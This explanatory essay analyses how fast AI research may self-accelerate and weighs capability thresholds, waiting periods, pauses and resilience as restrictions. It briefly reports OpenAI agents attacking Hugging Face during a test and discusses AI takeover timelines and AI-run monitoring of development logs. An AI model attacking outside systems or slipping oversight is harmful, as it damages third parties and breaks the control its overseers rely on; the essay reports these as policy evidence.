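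### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI would first help people write code, then take over parts of research under human direction, and eventually carry out whole research projects. In METR's account, AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers and contributes little on its own, which suggests that the company is still in the earlier part of this path. The participants disagreed about what would happen after full automation. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.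 Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies.

Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this is not a reliable guide to views in the AI field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 per cent agreed to take part. They recruited some participants because of their publications on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also ended just before October 2025, when METR's period of faster growth begins, so participants gave their expectations before most of the evidence described here existed.

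Seventeen participants thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced AI for their own use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a system that speeds up AI research would also help competitors. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, since chips that are serving customers can't also run the company's own research. But ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment, which pushes companies towards release. If companies or governments do keep their most advanced systems private, public benchmarks will become a worse guide to internal progress just as acceleration becomes more important to detect.

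### The next doubling

The faster progress at Anthropic could be a one-off gain or the early part of a lasting feedback loop, and either would have led to similar scores so far. If researchers have handed AI the coding and routine experiments that were easiest to delegate, the pace might now level off, or fall as ideas get harder to find. Since automation can cause a burst of progress even if the returns parameter r is below 1, one fast year is weak evidence about r.

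METR sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it found no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. Anthropic appears to be at least as worried. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) links to a TechCrunch article under the headline that Anthropic "warns that it's very close" to recursive self-improvement. Neither judgement includes a date by which the pace might double again, and METR's estimate of the current pace is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

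Another doubling in the pace of progress would take time to show up in capability scores. At 15 points a year, the top score rises 3.75 points in three months, and at 30 points a year it rises 7.5. That 3.75-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-preview spans about seven points. After six months, the difference would be 7.5 points and much harder to dismiss as noise, but AI would already be half a year ahead of the current trend.

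A change in where research ideas come from might be visible sooner. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, launched in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

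## What each view implies for restrictions on AI

If AI becomes dangerous through many small gains, a regulator may never see a release that clearly should be banned. Suppose each new model brings large benefits and adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator who judges the models one at a time could reasonably approve them all. After a hundred releases, the combined chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent, and the same regulator would probably have refused a single proposal with that much risk.

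A jump creates the opposite problem. The dangerous model would stand out from its predecessors, but only once somebody had built it.

### Drawing a line on a slope

One remedy for creeping approval is to compare every model with a fixed baseline instead of with its predecessor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote says that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic compared each model with last month's, which might already do most of what a specialist can, no release would seem to make much difference.

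Even with a fixed baseline, lawmakers have to decide how far above it is too far. No point on a smooth curve stands out, so they have to choose one partly by convention, as they do with speed limits. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, but a limit of 30 still keeps most people from driving at 60.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the same difficulty with recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, a future model might build its successor without human involvement. Amodei wants to draw a principled line somewhere between the two.

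Lawmakers also have to decide when to restrict AI. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that early rules may be badly designed because nobody understands the risks yet, but a mature understanding could easily take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough "if-then commitments", which are promises to take certain precautions if a model shows a certain ability, and keep revising them as they learn. This suits gradual progress, because companies discover mistakes in the early versions while models are still fairly weak. If AI jumps, the first serious test of a commitment could involve a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, leaving no chance to revise the commitment afterward.

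The main restrictions that people propose depend on different assumptions:

| Restriction | What it limits | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability or computing power | Models gain less between tests than the safety margin allows |
| Speed limits | The use of new models in AI research | AI's own help is speeding up progress, and someone can check compliance |
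| Bans | All development beyond a chosen point | The point comes before the danger, and every leading country complies |
| Resilience and ordinary regulation | The damage AI can do | Limiting factors leave society enough time to adapt |

### Thresholds and the gap between tests

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule requires safeguards, a review or a halt. It fails if a model can go from safe to dangerous between two tests. For a capability that doubles at a steady rate:

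gain between tests = 2^(months between tests ÷ months per doubling)

| Time between tests | Gain if horizons double every four months | Gain if they double every two months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Twelve months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a rule requires strict safeguards at 10 hours, a fourfold safety margin. If the developer tests every six months and the time horizon doubles every four months, a model family that was just under 10 hours at one test will be at about 28 hours by the next, so the safeguards will start before the models become dangerous. If the doubling time falls to two months, the horizon will reach 80 hours by the next test, and the developer will have had dangerous models for two months without knowing it.

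The developer also needs time to act on a test result. At four months per doubling, a fourfold margin lasts eight months, so six-monthly tests leave only two months to put the safeguards in place. At two months per doubling, the same margin lasts four months, and monthly tests would leave three.

Measurement error also reduces the safety margin. The upper end of METR's time horizon range for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the central estimate. With a similar error, a model with an estimated time horizon of 10 hours could already have passed 40.

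*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explicitly makes the assumption behind this kind of rule. It calls the assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly smoothly. If this holds, developers can try out safeguards on slightly weaker systems first. But capability could still rise very quickly without violating the assumption if AI systems multiplied research effort tenfold in a few months. Developers would therefore do better to schedule tests by research effort and computing power than by the calendar.

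Progress so far is compatible with approximate continuity. In the 19 months after o1-preview, no record-setting model raised the Epoch Capabilities Index by much more than six points. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is little more than one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so none of these models would have used up a fourfold margin. But a jump could use up that margin without being historically large. At four months per doubling, a model that arrives eight months ahead of the trend is enough.

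All of this assumes that the danger point is known, but the simulated network attacks described earlier suggest that it is hard to find. Before those tests, nobody could have said what score on an ordinary benchmark would separate a model that stalls halfway from one that completes the attack.

Thresholds for computing power avoid some of these problems, because a company knows before it starts training how much computing power it will use. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI covers models above 10^26. These thresholds are easy to apply, but they become less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, two years from now a model just below 10^26 operations will match one that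 needs 9 × 10^26 today. To keep the rule equally strict, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and by more if AI speeds up research.

A computing-power threshold also misses gains that need no training, such as GPT-6 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 with better memory features. A jump that came from a new idea rather than a larger training run might need too little computing power for any such rule to apply.

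### Anthropic's doubled-pace threshold

Most thresholds measure how capable a model is. One of Anthropic's thresholds measures how fast capability is growing, so it tests more directly for feedback.

Either of two developments would meet the threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling the pace of progress is a much more demanding standard than doubling researchers' productivity.

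The baseline is whichever is faster, the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling. According to a document dated the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

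Relying on expectations makes sense if progress is gradual but accelerating, because a benchmark trend shows a faster pace only after researchers have done the work that produced it. In an October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR thinks Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. If it had crossed by then, the declaration came almost four months late, long enough for time horizons to double.

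The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them, because Anthropic had removed them from the public report. In this case the company had little reason to exaggerate, and at least one outsider reached a similar conclusion. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could forecast less acceleration, and outsiders would be equally unable to check that forecast.

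The effect of a threshold also depends on the measures it triggers. At this one, Anthropic plans several measures, none of which would halt development: ambitious security research, a log of all critical AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' alignment, stronger attempts to break its own safeguards, and risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including that developers make a strong argument that even their most privileged employees could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. But it says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development.

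That reasoning is sound for a company that would lose its influence by stopping. It also means that the threshold serves as a warning to everyone else, and so far no law requires anyone to act when it is reached.

### A waiting period for new models

A limit on the pace of AI progress can be set without knowing the point at which AI becomes dangerous. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies and a general limit on the pace of progress. The most specific principle is a waiting period, which would limit recursive self-improvement by requiring a fixed delay before a new model may be used to improve later models.

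Amodei wants the law to set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days and may lengthen the delay later. Anthropic's rule applies to each model that advances the frontier and exempts safety research. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from getting out of control.

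An invented example shows what such a delay does. A company's present model helps it to produce the next one in 180 days. Each new model speeds up research, so each generation takes only 70 per cent as long as the last: 126 days, then 88, and so on. With no waiting period, the tenth new generation arrives after 583 days. Under a waiting period, the company goes on using its older models until each new one becomes available for research:

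| Waiting period | Delay to the tenth generation | Time taken by the last five generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84 days |
| 14 days | 37 days | 104 days |
| 60 days | 134 days | 146 days |
| 90 days | 187 days | 171 days |
| Nine months | About 420 days | 279 days |

Nine waits of 60 days total 540 days, but they delay the company by only 134 days, because research continues during each wait, just more slowly. A waiting period delays progress only to the extent that new models speed up research, since otherwise the older models would do the work equally fast. People who doubt that AI can accelerate its own development therefore have little reason to object to the rule on grounds of lost progress.

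The wait has the largest effect when progress is fastest. A 60-day wait adds only 18 days to the second generation, but it lengthens the last five generations from under three months to almost five months. By Ord's argument, the wait also rules out infinite growth at a fixed date, although research in this example still keeps accelerating.

The results depend on the example's assumptions that chips are not scarce, training has no fixed duration and the company obeys the rule. If experiments or training runs already limited the pace of research, new models would speed it up less, so the wait would delay research less. If researchers saved their best ideas during each wait and then tested them all with the new model, they would recover part of the lost time.

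People must also use the time well for waiting to be useful. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says this let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is some evidence that a short delay can allow real safety work. But in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that "an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the example, even 90 days gains only about half a year, and nine months is the only period in the table that gains a year or more.

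### Too weak, or too much power for regulators?

Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, finds the 14-day rule almost laughably small. He supposes that six more generations will lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, and that nothing else happens during each 14-day wait. The rule would then delay that AI by 84 days in total. He says he chose these assumptions to be generous, and the invented example supports him on one point, since older models that keep working during the waits shorten the delay further.

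Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to slow down slightly, and Häggström says he should stop the car. The comparison works well if the driver can't see the edge at all, but less well if slowing down helps him see it. Amodei expects that slowing down to test each new model for two months would reveal some of the danger.

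Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The second problem is more serious because much safety research also makes models more useful. For example, a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also help train a more capable model.

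*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal that deals with some of this. A developer would send an independent auditor a "hash", or short fingerprint, of the exact weights of each new version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a minimum number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The fingerprint would prove when the wait began without revealing the model. In an emergency the auditor could release one version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

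This rule would also cover companies that try to evade it through small improvements, because it applies as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Suppose "substantially" means five points on a capability index. If a company improves its model two points at a time, the third version is six points above the last model to complete the waiting period, so the rule applies. If the rule compared each version only with the previous one, the company would never have to wait.

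Amodei's version of the waiting period stops a new model from improving later ones but lets the company use it for other work. annawang's version blocks all internal use except safety testing, so it also offers some protection if a single model turns out to be far above the trend. Neither version makes testing itself safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test.

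annawang would let companies continue training during the wait. If the law blocked training, developers would have a reason to produce fewer intermediate versions for testers, and better algorithms would pile up in the meantime. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer delay, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

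Some in the industry think the rule is dangerous for a different reason. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that only companies with many lawyers could cope with the rules, which would let them shut out newcomers. Amodei's waiting period is less open to this complaint than most rules, because it applies only to frontier models, which small companies rarely have. The complaint about officials' power applies to any strong regulator, and an agency that could lengthen the wait at its discretion would have considerable power over which company leads.

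Companies give competition as their main reason for not voluntarily waiting 60 days. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own research. Such a company has a strong incentive to interpret a voluntary rule loosely, and applying the same rule to every competitor would put each of them at much less of a disadvantage.

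Even a law would need reliable inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi reports that they have not fully delivered it, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a company could write one document to satisfy a law on risk reports and do its real planning in another.

### Stopping before a danger point

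Someone who expects no warning has little use for tests or short delays. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten doublings of capability. Allowing three more doublings before stopping, about a year at the present pace, would then mean a 30 per cent chance of stopping too late. People who think dangerous abilities give clear signs in advance can continue and watch for those signs. People who expect a jump, or a threshold that nobody can see beforehand, can reduce the risk only by stopping sooner.

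Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt in their book, but support for stopping now extends beyond people who expect a jump. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is consistent with his older views, because if progress is smooth but extremely fast, a regulator may have no time to respond even when there are warning signs.

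The most detailed plan for a pause is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, which describes year by year the best course of action the group's staff can think of. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, because the United States can't control the situation while each country fears that the other will race ahead. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, frontier research would stop for a couple of years while the industry built the means to continue safely.

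While restrictions last, people would go without the medicine, science and wealth that better AI would have brought. Semafor's reporter thinks this loss is smaller than it seems, since existing models could drive years of growth as companies build more data centres and learn to use the models. That argument is plausible for most of the economy, but weaker for problems that present models can't solve, such as diseases that need a scientific breakthrough.

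A pause could also produce the kind of jump it was meant to prevent. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years, but algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year and the supply of AI chips keeps doubling every seven months. When the ban ends, or when somebody breaks it, a developer could train a model with nearly a hundred times as much effective computing power as before. Stopping research as well as training, as Plan A proposes, would make this increase smaller. Lifting the ban in stages, with tests at each stage, would make the remaining increase less dangerous.

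It is also unclear who would comply with a pause. When Amodei called for only a slowdown in September, the heads of several rival companies backed him. But President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is far from an agreement to stop. Verifying a pause would require close inspection of data centres in both countries, and Semafor calls some of Plan A's methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out".

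One company could stop without waiting for anyone else, an option its supporters call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Häggström favours it on moral grounds, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. If the company that stops is only a few months ahead of its rivals, they will soon reach the same point, perhaps with less care. Stopping would help mainly if it persuaded governments or rival companies that the danger was real.

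Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that the concern about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country. His answer would show how much his case depends on the belief that safe development is possible, which is the claim he argues for least.

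### Resilience and ordinary regulation

People who expect limiting factors to persist tend to see all these measures as solutions to the wrong problem. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. They expect dangerous uses to face many of the same delays, so governments would see most harms while they were still small and could respond with familiar tools such as product standards and liability.

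Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. This includes stronger defences for critical computer systems, reporting of AI accidents and more technical expertise in government. They argue that many protections belong outside the model. A model helping to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, but an email provider can detect and block a fraudulent campaign.

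They also warn that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could make society more fragile. If safety depends on nobody else having a dangerous model, one leak defeats the strategy. A leak matters less if defenders have prepared for attackers with good models. Restricting AI to a few companies would also concentrate power, which is one of the harms that could accumulate into a catastrophe.

How well resilience works depends on how quickly defences improve relative to attacks. If an attack has 50 steps, a model makes an error on 2 per cent of them, and any error ruins the attempt, the attack succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises the success rate to 61 per cent, and defenders have to double the number of steps to 100 to bring it back to about 36 per cent. If error rates halve every four years, defenders may well keep up. If they halve every few months, as recent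 trends in time horizons suggest for some tasks, hospitals and small businesses will struggle to keep up.

The case for relying on resilience alone therefore depends on the limiting factors holding. The evidence in earlier sections suggests that coordination costs and bottlenecks slow AI research without stopping it, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes it look less likely that society will have decades to adjust. But Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about adoption even if they are wrong about research. Models might improve very quickly inside AI companies while most of the economy changes slowly. Resilience would then protect against many ordinary harms but do little about a dangerous system inside a company.

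Liability has a similar limit. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them. thezvi agrees, and both say liability is not enough on its own. It gives companies a good reason to prevent damage they could afford to pay for. It has less effect on disasters that would cost far more than a company is worth, since bankruptcy caps the penalty, and it has no effect on a catastrophe that would leave no courts to enforce it.

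Better cyber defences and accident reporting would help on every view, so people can support them without agreeing on how AI will become dangerous. The views conflict most directly over open-weight models. A company can withdraw a service that proves harmful, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so anyone who fears that models could become dangerous at an unforeseen threshold has reason to ban their release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather give defenders wide access to the same tools. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, so defenders have roughly that long to fix the weaknesses that leading models find before open-weight models can find them too.
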